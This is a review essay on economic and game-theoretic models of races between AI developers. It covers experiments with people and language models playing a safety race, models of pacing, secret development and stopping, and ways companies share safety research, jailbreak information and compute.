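Larger differences in skill can also lower the risk of disaster. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, leads would be larger relative to the speed gained by cutting safety. With full information, two teams and e = 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 23%.

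The model has only one round, so no team can retaliate against another for cutting safety or build a reputation for care. It fits a short race to a final breakthrough better than a long series of releases. In later models, the race unfolds over time.

### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race of many rounds. The experiment adapted the model from *To regulate or not* (2019), in which careful developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly, while careless ones risk a setback to themselves. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Each received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5.

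Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either a safe move, which advanced their company 1 step, or an unsafe one, which advanced it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, and players who tied split it.

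In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both played safe and 2 each if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. In the usual notation, T is 2.4, P is 2, R is 1 and S is 0.6, so each round on its own is a Deadlock.

The risk of a setback makes the race as a whole a different game. A player that wins or ties can lose everything it has earned, with a probability equal to the maximum risk times the share of rounds it played unsafe. If both players are always safe, each expects 59 points, which is half the prize plus 9 points from the rounds. If both are always unsafe, each expects 68 × (1 − maximum risk). Mutual safety is therefore better once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%.

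If only one player is always unsafe, its expected total is 121.6 × (1 − maximum risk), while its safe rival's is 5.4. Comparing the four totals shows that the maximum risk alone determines which game two such players are in.

| Maximum risk | Choice between always safe and always unsafe |
|---|---|
| Below 13.2% | Deadlock |
| 13.2% to 51.5% | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 51.5% to 92.1% | Stag Hunt |
| Above 92.1% | Harmony |

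Fernández Domingos and Han used maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%. By this measure, one group played a Deadlock, two played a Stag Hunt, and none played a Prisoner's Dilemma.

But players could also respond to each other, which makes always playing safe a poor strategy. Against a rival that always plays safe, a player can make one unsafe move at the start, stay half a step ahead and take the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, this carries a setback risk of less than 7%. When the researchers added strategies that copy the opponent's last move, always playing safe was not an equilibrium in any of the three groups. When the maximum risk was 90%, the only equilibrium was to start safe and then copy the opponent.

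People responded much less sharply to the risk. After the first round, they played unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their general willingness to gamble would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how people were playing.

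They then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the main analysis, an opponent's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player who had just played safe in a level race would play unsafe next. This resembles the conditional cooperation seen in laboratory Prisoner's Dilemmas.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of playing unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant when the analysis included the player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). If the player had just played unsafe and its opponent safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the effects of the opponent's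 move and of falling behind both narrowly missed significance. The pattern is plausible but needs a new experiment designed to test it.

Even if such an experiment confirmed the pattern, it would not show that people care about relative gains for their own sake. A player that finished behind lost a prize far larger than its earnings from the rounds, so someone who cared only about money would also want to catch up. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment also cannot show how much more safely people would have acted without one.

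### An experiment with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the same race. They ran 60 players per model and compared the players' first five rounds with those of the people in the earlier experiment.

| Players | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
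| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two from Google. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but the opponent's last move, by far the best predictor of what people did next, was a poor predictor of what GPT-5.4-nano did. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. People varied much more from one another than copies of any one model did.

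Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16%, 27% and 22% of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither became steadily less safe as rivals joined, unlike the players in the one-shot model. But adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, so this is weak evidence about how the number of players affects safety.

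The instructions affected the models far more. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. The results therefore depend heavily on what the experimenter tells the model about its role.

It is also unclear how well the seven models in the comparison understood the race, because the researchers tested comprehension on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, instead. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. The seven models may have done better.

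Neither experiment shows what AI companies would do. A company's board answers to regulators and investors, and it can take months over a decision, consult lawyers and engineers, and negotiate with rivals. The participants had two minutes for each move and could not talk to their opponents. They also knew exactly how much risk each unsafe move added, which no AI developer knows. If companies came to rely on language models to plan their strategy, the models' tendencies would matter more, but the companies would also write the models' instructions.

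The races also differ from the feared AI disaster in who suffers. Only a player that won or tied could have a setback, so a player could avoid the risk by staying behind. Always playing safe was therefore better than always playing unsafe, even against a rival that was always unsafe, when the maximum risk was above 92.1%. The result would be different if a single disaster wiped out both players' earnings, and its chance equalled the maximum risk whether one player or both always played unsafe. The safe player's 5.4 points would then be at risk too, and always playing unsafe would be the better of the two replies to an unsafe rival at any maximum risk below 100%.

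## Racing and slowing down when a disaster would hit every developer

A repeated game offers the same payoffs every round, and the one-shot race gives each team a single decision. In a real race, a developer's progress carries over from year to year, changing its own profits, its rival's profits and the danger both face from then on. A disaster could also end both developers' profits at once, leaving nobody to retaliate. In 2026, economists published several models of such races to study when the shared danger is enough to make self-interested developers slow down.

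### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can each develop at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a hazard, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The hazard lasts until the threshold catches up, even if the companies pause. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

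If a company's capability is a and its rival's is b, its profit is e^(αa − βb). α measures how much the company's own progress adds to its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress takes away. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the companies discount future profits at a rate of 3, and the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold. Both companies start with capability level with safety. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of 1, and future profits are worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or about 0.345, for each unit of current profit. If both pace, advancing capability only as fast as safety, profits grow at only 0.5 but there is no hazard, so future profits are worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4, and both companies prefer to pace.

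Racing together instead of pacing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to profit growth but also brings the hazard. Racing together is better for both developers when the hazard is below that number, which is 0.5 here.

If a company expects its rival to race whatever happens, slowing down is pointless when the two are exactly level, because the rival will cross the threshold anyway. But if the company is slightly ahead, it can keep the frontier at the threshold for a while by slowing down. For each unit of time it does so, it avoids the hazard but gives up 1 − g of capability, which costs it (1 − g)α in profit growth. The rival's capability is the same either way, so β doesn't matter. A leader therefore keeps racing if the hazard is below (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example.

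| Hazard | What Fudenberg and Koh find |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Always racing is an equilibrium, and the companies never pace permanently |
| 0.5 to 1 | Always racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not |

At a hazard of 0.9, the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other, as in a Stag Hunt. Suppose A is level with safety and 0.1 ahead of B. If A paces while B races, B catches up after 0.2 units of time. Pacing is worth 0.370 to A if B then paces too, but only 0.340 if B keeps racing and A has to start racing again. Racing from the beginning is worth 0.345, so A will slow down only if it expects B to do the same once they are level.

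Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, they fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a hazard of 0.9 is high enough to rule out permanent racing. Ruling it out depends on the hazard jumping to 0.9 as soon as the companies cross the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard instead rises gradually from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can. In that case, a company that races gets ahead of safety so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build.

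When the companies start also matters. If they are level with each other but already above the threshold, they have to pause and live with the hazard until safety catches up. In the example, pausing is better for both than continuing to race only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold, a distance they would cover in 0.12 units of racing. A gradually rising hazard would leave more room to turn back, but a late start would still make restraint less attractive.

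### The threat to resume racing

The companies in these equilibria look only at the current state of the race and ignore how they got there. Fudenberg and Koh also examine grim trigger, in which both companies pace until either one departs from pacing, and then race forever. As long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, companies that start level can pace forever in a subgame perfect equilibrium if and only if, at every capability level they will reach, each values permanent pacing at least as much as mutual racing.

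This condition is much weaker than the one in the ordinary repeated game, where a larger temptation T means that cooperation requires more patience. Here a rival responds at once, before a company can get far ahead, so the company has no time to exploit it. The ceiling on the hazard makes the threat credible, because above it a company that got ahead would sometimes rather slow down than keep racing. The result also holds for many other profit functions, provided a company's own progress always raises its profit by at least some minimum percentage and its rival's progress never does.

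Below the first cutoff, the companies are in a Deadlock because both prefer mutual racing to mutual pacing. The rest of the world may not share this preference. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the companies only their own future profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also counted others' losses.

Cooperation between the companies does not always mean safety, either. If they are patient enough and the hazard is between the two cutoffs, taking turns developing beyond the threshold is also an equilibrium, and it gives both of them more than pacing does. Each accepts the danger of the other's turn in exchange for having its own. The companies in the running example are too impatient for this, but for more patient ones the most profitable bargain could be more dangerous than the one outsiders would hope for.

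### Development that rivals cannot see

AI companies often use systems internally before releasing them. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. In the model, the rival sees only deployed systems, and only deployed systems earn profits or create danger.

Suppose A starts racing in secret while B paces. Once the new systems begin to reach the market, A's profits grow at 2 − 0.5, or 1.5, until B responds. If B never responded, A's future profits would be worth 1/(3 − 1.5 + 0.9), or about 0.417, which is more than the 0.4 from pacing. If B responded at once, they would be worth 0.345. With a lag of L, they are worth

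0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L).

This reaches 0.4 when L is about 0.61, so pacing is possible only if the lag is no longer than that. With a lag of that length, A would be about 0.30 ahead when B found out, and A would keep that lead because both would then race at the same speed.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is possible |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | pacing is impossible |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
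| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any lag |

A moderate danger therefore supports pacing only if the companies can see each other's progress quickly. At high hazards, they can keep pacing without monitoring because racing in secret is too dangerous even if the rival never responds. But when development is hidden, both companies racing is also an equilibrium at every hazard. This result uses Nash equilibrium, a weaker test than the one behind the first table, and reflects the earlier point that a company gains nothing by slowing down while an equally advanced rival races.

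The limit of 0.61 is measured in an arbitrary unit of time. If the unit is ten years, the discount rate is 30% a year, the hazard is 9% a year and the longest tolerable lag is about six years. If the unit is one year, the figures are 300%, 90% and seven months. More patient companies can tolerate a longer lag, and halving the discount rate would raise the limit from 0.61 to about 1.4. The tolerable lag may also change during an agreement. In the pause between countries that Gan studied, growing compute steadily shortened the time available to respond to a secret advance.

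A more serious weakness is the assumption that internal systems are harmless until release. A company might lose control of a system that it uses only for its own research. Fudenberg and Koh cite a report by the evaluation organisation METR on the gap between internal and public capabilities, and that report assesses misalignment risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If hidden systems are dangerous too, a secret race is more dangerous for the company running it than the model assumes, which should deter some cheating. But it also exposes the other company to a danger that it cannot see. The model also leaves out the possibility that a hidden system could help build the next one, which could make the cheater's lead grow during the lag.

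### When stopping is permanent

The companies discussed so far could slow down and speed up again. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each advance at a fixed speed until they stop, and can never restart. The danger comes from developing new technology, so it ends once both have stopped, and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier ends up between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is where a company would stop if its rival had never made any progress. The ceiling is where two equally advanced companies would stop if each thought its rival was about to stop. Each would keep going as long as one more step would raise its own profit by a larger percentage than the hazard.

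Neither company goes past the ceiling, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop too rather than go on alone. If one company stops before the ceiling, the other will continue and get ahead. The companies therefore either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different times before it. They can't plan to stop together earlier, because each would gain by continuing a little longer.

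In one of the paper's examples, the companies divide a prize according to how far apart they are. The prize a company competes for grows at a rate of 0.3 with its own technology, and γ measures how sensitive its share is to a lead. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. Since the companies advance at one unit of technology per unit of time, the floor and ceiling in the table can also be read as dates.

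| γ | Share won with a one-unit lead | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 73% | 1.9 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.6 | 4.7 | 94% |

If the two developers could make a binding agreement to stop together, they would stop at 1.0 in every row, because neither would take any share from the other if both went further. A greater reward for being ahead doesn't change that stopping point, but it can more than triple how far they go without an agreement, even though each sees everything the other does.

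The companies have little to threaten each other with, because one that has stopped can't start again to punish its rival for continuing. Fudenberg and Koh note that if stopping were reversible, the threat to resume could support stopping well before the ceiling, but it could also sustain races beyond it. Shutting down a research programme and losing its staff might be close to permanent, but a company that pauses training can usually restart, so the reversible case seems closer to most proposals for an AI slowdown.

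The ceiling also depends on the danger ending when development ends. If the hazard persists after both stop, each company has to live with the existing danger anyway, and only the additional danger from going further discourages it. The condition for stopping becomes

percentage gain from one more step ≤ increase in the hazard/(discount rate + hazard).

When the hazard grows at a rate of 0.4, the right-hand side cannot exceed 0.4. With γ = 1, the gain from one more step is 0.8, so the ceiling disappears and neither company has a reason to stop, however dangerous the technology becomes. Fudenberg and Koh describe this as having nothing left to lose. Danger also persists in their other model, but that model avoids the problem because safety research eventually catches up if companies wait.

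### Trust and faster detection

Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. A company would find this hard to know in advance. Fudenberg and Koh study the problem with a model in which, when one company stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay.

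They use an example in which the hazard is so high that both companies would want to stop immediately if they could do it together. Suppose a unit of time is a year. The hazard is then 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year of racing, and the discount rate is 10%. Own progress raises profit at a rate of α = 0.5 and a rival's lowers it at β = 0.25. If both stop now, each can expect profits worth ten times its current yearly profit, compared with about 1.2 times if both race forever. (The numbers break the paper's stated condition that the discount rate exceed α − β, but the calculations below do not need it.)

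If each company is sure that the other is rational, racing forever is still an equilibrium when news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. A company that stopped first would be exposed for too long to a rival that had not yet heard about the stop. If news arrives faster than that, every equilibrium ends in a stop.

Now suppose the rival may be a company that never stops. The companies are in one of three zones of trust, depending on how likely the rival seems to be rational. The zones below assume an average detection delay of two years.

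| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Both race forever in every equilibrium |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | They may stop together immediately or race forever |
| Above 17.4% | Stopping first can pay, which limits the chance that two rational companies race forever |

In the highest zone, the upper limit on how often two rational companies race forever falls as each becomes more confident that the other is rational. If each thinks there is a 25% chance that the other is rational, they race forever at most 40% of the time. If each thinks there is a 50% chance, the limit is about 4%.

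Faster detection does not help at every level of trust. Suppose the companies are supposed to stop together today, but A could keep going until it sees that B has stopped. If B is rational, waiting harms A by prolonging the danger. If B never stops, waiting saves A from freezing its own technology while its rival keeps advancing. Faster detection reduces the harm from waiting because A can see sooner that B has stopped. This gives A more reason to wait, so the plan to stop together fails.

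Faster detection also makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow. If there is an 8.3% chance that the rival is rational, the expected loss from stopping beside a company that never stops is about 0.40 of a year's profit. Stopping together is an equilibrium if a company would lose more than that by waiting to check on the rival, and stopping first is worthwhile if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss.

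| Average detection delay | Expected cost of waiting to check | Expected gain from stopping first | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 0.46 | 0.10 | They may stop together or race forever |
| 1 year | 0.26 | 0.29 | Both race forever |
| 6 months | 0.16 | 0.42 | Stopping first can pay |

Early stopping disappears when the average delay falls below about 2.3 years and becomes possible again below about seven months. Even then, two rational companies in the model could still race forever up to 90% of the time with a six-month delay, and up to 30% of the time with instant detection.

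These low levels of trust matter in the example only because stopping in time is worth so much more than racing. The reversal also depends on stopping being permanent. If a company could restart after finding that its rival had not stopped, it would lose less by stopping first and have less reason to wait. In the model of pacing, where companies can change speed at any time and know that they are both rational, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder.

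### How much a prize speeds up the race

Gan tries to estimate how fast companies would race, which neither of these models does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses invented numbers to model three companies, each choosing what share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. The race runs from an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any company destroys what all three would have earned. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year lead over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5.

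In the main case, the three companies put half their compute into research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a single rule set all three companies' research shares to maximise their joint value, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. The research share would fall to 0.06%, though total compute would keep doubling every six months and grow about 2,900-fold over that period.

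Gan attributes the difference to two forces. Each company competes for the prize, and each counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, because the other two bear the rest. Delaying one more month lowers a company's expected payoff by 0.25% through discounting and by 2.5% through worse odds of winning the prize. If the company counted the whole danger, it would accept the delay in return for a cut of 2.75 percentage points in the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added together). Because it counts only a third, it requires a cut three times as large.

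| Forces at work | Hazard reduction required for a month's delay | Share of compute on research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest for the prize only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Ignoring others' share of the danger only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

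Because each force strengthens the other, the share of the extra risk due to the contest depends on which force one removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the possible reduction. Removing it second lowers the risk from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of the possible reduction. The average share is 65%. If the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the two shares fall to 69% and 20%, and their average to 44%. The contest therefore matters in every case, but whether it is the main cause depends on how dangerous one thinks the technology is.

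More companies make the race faster. Two companies would spend 11% of their compute on research and finish in about 28 months, with a 53% risk. Four would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and finish in under 15 months, with an 81% risk. With each additional company, the others take a smaller share of the danger into account and have one more rival to take the prize from. Snidal, by contrast, found that two rivals can strike a deal more easily when there are more players.

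These figures assume that adding companies doesn't change the total danger at a given research share. If each new company adds its own danger instead, companies may devote less compute to research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five companies. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, companies in this model race even though they expect artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off.

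One company's restraint helps much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the others reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. But when the prize is small compared with what every survivor gets anyway, a company that slows down slightly causes its rivals to speed up.

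Gan says the calibration is illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose how strongly a head start affects the prize so that companies would spend half their compute on research. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption, and Gan uses the model to work out what would have to be true for companies to choose it. If the race at full speed would take less than about 13 months, or if its risk is below about 12%, companies in the model would not choose that speed, however strongly a head start affected the prize.

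The 69-month figure also depends on how useful delay is. In the model, safety research makes every later system less dangerous, and slower development gives that research more time. Without this benefit, slower progress would only prolong exposure to the risk, and even a common rule would not slow the race. Gan also leaves out the revenue companies would earn during development, so delay costs them little beyond discounting. If the companies would accept at most 12 extra months, the best common rule would lower the risk only to 47%.

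Each company in Gan's model picks one research share and keeps it for the whole race, so no company can speed up to punish another. This is the model's most important restriction for cooperation. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, but this follows partly from excluding the threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The 27% figure is a better guide to what happens when rivals make no promise than when they have agreed to respond to each other.

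### Two ways that rivalry enters the race

Stronger rivalry makes restraint easier in one of these models and harder in the others. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, raising β, so that a rival's progress does more harm, lowers the first cutoff, which makes pacing possible at lower hazards. In *Racing to Ruin*, a greater reward for being ahead raises the ceiling. In Gan's model, doubling the effect of a head start on the odds of winning raises research from 50% to 95% of compute, and halving it lowers research to 8%.

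The difference comes from how each change affects a company's own gain from moving faster. Raising β does not change that gain, but it makes mutual racing worse because each company's progress undoes more of the other's profit, so both have more to lose if cooperation breaks down. In *Racing to Ruin*, β has no effect on the ceiling when profits take this form, and a higher β makes slow detection easier to tolerate. In the example of the trusting companies, raising β from 0.25 to 0.4 means that racing forever becomes an equilibrium at an average delay of 18 years instead of 15.

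In a contest for a larger share, a company gains more by getting ahead, and its rival loses more by falling behind. In the pacing model, this is like raising α and β by the same amount. The table shows the effect of each change at a hazard of 0.9, with g still at 0.5 and the discount rate at 3.

| | α | β | First cutoff | Second cutoff | Longest lag at which pacing is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
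| Original example | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.61 |
| A rival's progress does more harm | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Being ahead is worth more | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.19 |

When being ahead is worth more, the first cutoff stays the same, because two companies that remain level have no lead to benefit from, whether they both race or both pace. But racing remains an equilibrium at higher hazards, and pacing requires secret cheating to be detected much faster, because the cheater gets more from its lead.

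The last row also shows what would happen if the companies cared about relative gains, which none of these models assumes. Suppose each company values its profit at that profit times (own profit/rival's profit)^k, so being ahead raises the value and being behind lowers it. With the original α and β and k = 1/3, the payoffs are exactly those in the last row. As in the repeated game between equals, caring about position increases the temptation to cheat but doesn't change the value of mutual cooperation or mutual defection. If the companies minded being behind but put no extra value on being ahead, the longest lag would stay at 0.61, because a company that cheats is never behind.

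*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic about the same forces. It concludes that a worse disaster widens the conditions under which rivals deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it. It assumes that the rival is already accelerating, whatever one does. Fudenberg and Koh would agree that slowing down is pointless for a company level with a rival that always races. The disagreement is over whether the rival would respond to restraint, and neither side's mathematics can settle that.

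The paper's remedies include sharing the prize, which directly reduces the reward for being ahead. By Gan's numbers, if all three companies split half of the prize equally, whichever arrived first, they would cut research from 50% to about 8% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%.

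## Sharing safety research, sharing compute and promising restraint

The models of racing concern how fast companies develop, but A and B could also cooperate by sharing safety research or compute. Any number of developers can use the same research finding, while a chip can do only one job at a time, and a promise to develop slowly transfers nothing. These differences affect who benefits, whether the rival becomes a stronger competitor, and whether a partner can see a breach and withdraw its cooperation.

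### Findings that reduce harm and findings that improve products

Suppose A has found a way to block a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Writing up the method lowers A's payoff by half a point. If B adopts the method, an accident with B's system becomes less likely. That is worth 2 points to B and 1 to A, because an accident at B would also bring A new regulation and nervous customers. A therefore gains half a point by sending B the method, even if B never sends anything back.

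Other findings also improve products. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which made chatbots much more useful. Suppose such a finding is worth another 2 points to B, and A loses 1.5 points as customers switch to B. Sharing it leaves A 1 point worse off overall, so A wants something in return.

The table shows how a concern for relative gains changes both cases, if A and B can each send one finding a year.

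| Finding | Weight on relative gains (w) | Value to A of sending it | Lowest δ for a yearly exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reduces harm | 0 | 0.5 | no repetition needed |
| Only reduces harm | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.29 |
| Also improves products | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Also improves products | 0.5 | −3 | 0.67 |

Once w exceeds 0.25, A is reluctant to share even a finding that only reduces harm, because B gains 2 points from it and A gains half a point.

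### Publishing and private exchange

When developer A publishes safety research, every other developer can use it, including those that share nothing in return, and A can't take it back. If developer B later breaks a promise, A can stop publishing new work, but B keeps the old work, and every other reader also misses out on the new work. If A shares its findings privately, it can stop sending them to B and keep sending them to others.

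Suppose developer A has ten old findings, each worth 4 points to developer B, and wants B to report its accidents once a year. B loses 3 points each time it reports. If A publishes all ten findings today, B gains 40 points but has no reason to report, since A can't take the findings back. If A instead sends one finding after each report, B gains a net 1 point a year by reporting for ten years. The leader in Stafford and Trager's model likewise hands over its older discoveries one at a time.

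This threat works less well for findings that only reduce harm. If A doesn't care about relative gains, it loses half a point whenever it withholds such a finding, so B may doubt that A would follow through. Developers therefore give up little bargaining power by publishing such findings.

Publishing safety research can also benefit a developer even when rivals share nothing in return. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" in which other companies adopt Anthropic's published safety methods and copy practices that attract staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

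The evidence for this is Amodei's own experience of hiring. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi worries that job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that a company trying to lead on safety while racing to build more powerful systems encourages its rivals to do both.

Gan finds that if every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, though, companies publish late and keep some research private.

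### What developers have shared

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, runs a continuing private exchange of information. Its director told a congressional subcommittee that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). All its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about dangers particular to frontier AI (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

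The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to improve their safeguards. The Forum also planned to try sharing with non-member companies.

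Most of this is information about attacks and dangers, which does little to help a rival build a better product. But a warning about a dangerous capability may reveal how advanced a model is.

Sharing is voluntary, so a member that withholds a finding doesn't necessarily break a promise. Outsiders can't tell whether members contribute equally, because the update gives no figures for each company and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how the exchange works. The success the Forum reports is encouraging, but it could report much the same success if each company shared only what it was happy to give away.

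OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also cooperated against a common rival. According to the commentary *Frontier Model Forum*, they announced in April 2026 that they were sharing ways to detect Chinese attempts at distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model. Such sharing strengthens all three against outsiders and barely changes their positions relative to one another. Even companies that care about relative gains should therefore find it attractive, according to Snidal's argument about numbers.

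OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct exchange in 2025. According to Felstead, each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models. Each could learn about faults it had missed and easily see whether the other had delivered its results, but not whether those results were complete. Felstead sees a weakness in testing only released models, because customers are already using them. A similar exchange before release would be more useful, but it would reveal more to the rival.

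Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that by September 2026 the company had spent several weeks discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reports that the talks seemed to be more about cooperating on safety than about a broad agreement to slow down.

Access to a model can also be a club good. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* describes Project Glasswing, a consortium that Anthropic formed to search critical infrastructure for security weaknesses. Members share technical information and get access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic has not released publicly. Anthropic could in principle withdraw that access from a member that broke the rules, which it couldn't do once it had published the model. But the arrangement is not a bargain between equals, because the members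 depend on Anthropic more than Anthropic depends on any one of them.

### Lending chips

Compute is easier to withdraw than research. If A lends B some chips, A can measure how many hours B uses and cut B off within minutes. But A can't use those chips while B is using them, so swapping equal numbers of chip-hours benefits both only if they need them at different times.

Suppose a block of chip-hours is worth 1 point to a developer in a quiet month and 3 in a busy one, and A is busy when B is quiet. Each lends in its quiet months and borrows in its busy ones. A lender gives up 1 point now for 3 next month, so neither developer will stop lending if the monthly δ is at least one third. With w = 0.5, the minimum δ rises to 0.71, because the lender also minds that its rival gains 3 points. Even 0.71 is a low requirement for a monthly δ if the exchange seems likely to continue.

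Making sure that lent chips increase safety is harder. Suppose B has 100 chips and uses 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers, the same shares as in Gan's full-speed case. A lends B 5 more chips for safety research. If B adds them to its own 5, safety research in Gan's model produces knowledge about 21% faster. If B instead moves its own 5 chips to capability research, safety research continues at the same pace and capabilities advance about 5% faster. In both cases, A sees B doing only safety research on the lent chips.

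To tell the difference, A would have to know how B uses all its chips and how B would have used them without the loan. A could instead lend the chips to an independent evaluator to test B's models. This would still free some of B's chips if B had planned to run the same tests itself.

Felstead lists sharing compute for safety work as one of several ways AI companies could cooperate. He thinks it would speed up testing, help smaller developers, and stop companies from neglecting safety for lack of resources. He gives only an outline and leaves the terms of any agreement to later work.

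In an ordinary commercial lease, unlike in this proposal, the customer pays for the chips and can generally use them for any purpose, including capability research. A court can enforce the contract, so neither side has to rely on the threat of ending future cooperation. One AI developer renting chips from another therefore doesn't show that they cooperate on safety.

Investments between companies may weaken their rivalry more than leases do. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and will receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, according to AI Central. It therefore gains when OpenAI does well, even where their products compete. But the stake could also lead Microsoft to push OpenAI to move faster, if it expects speed to bring in more revenue.

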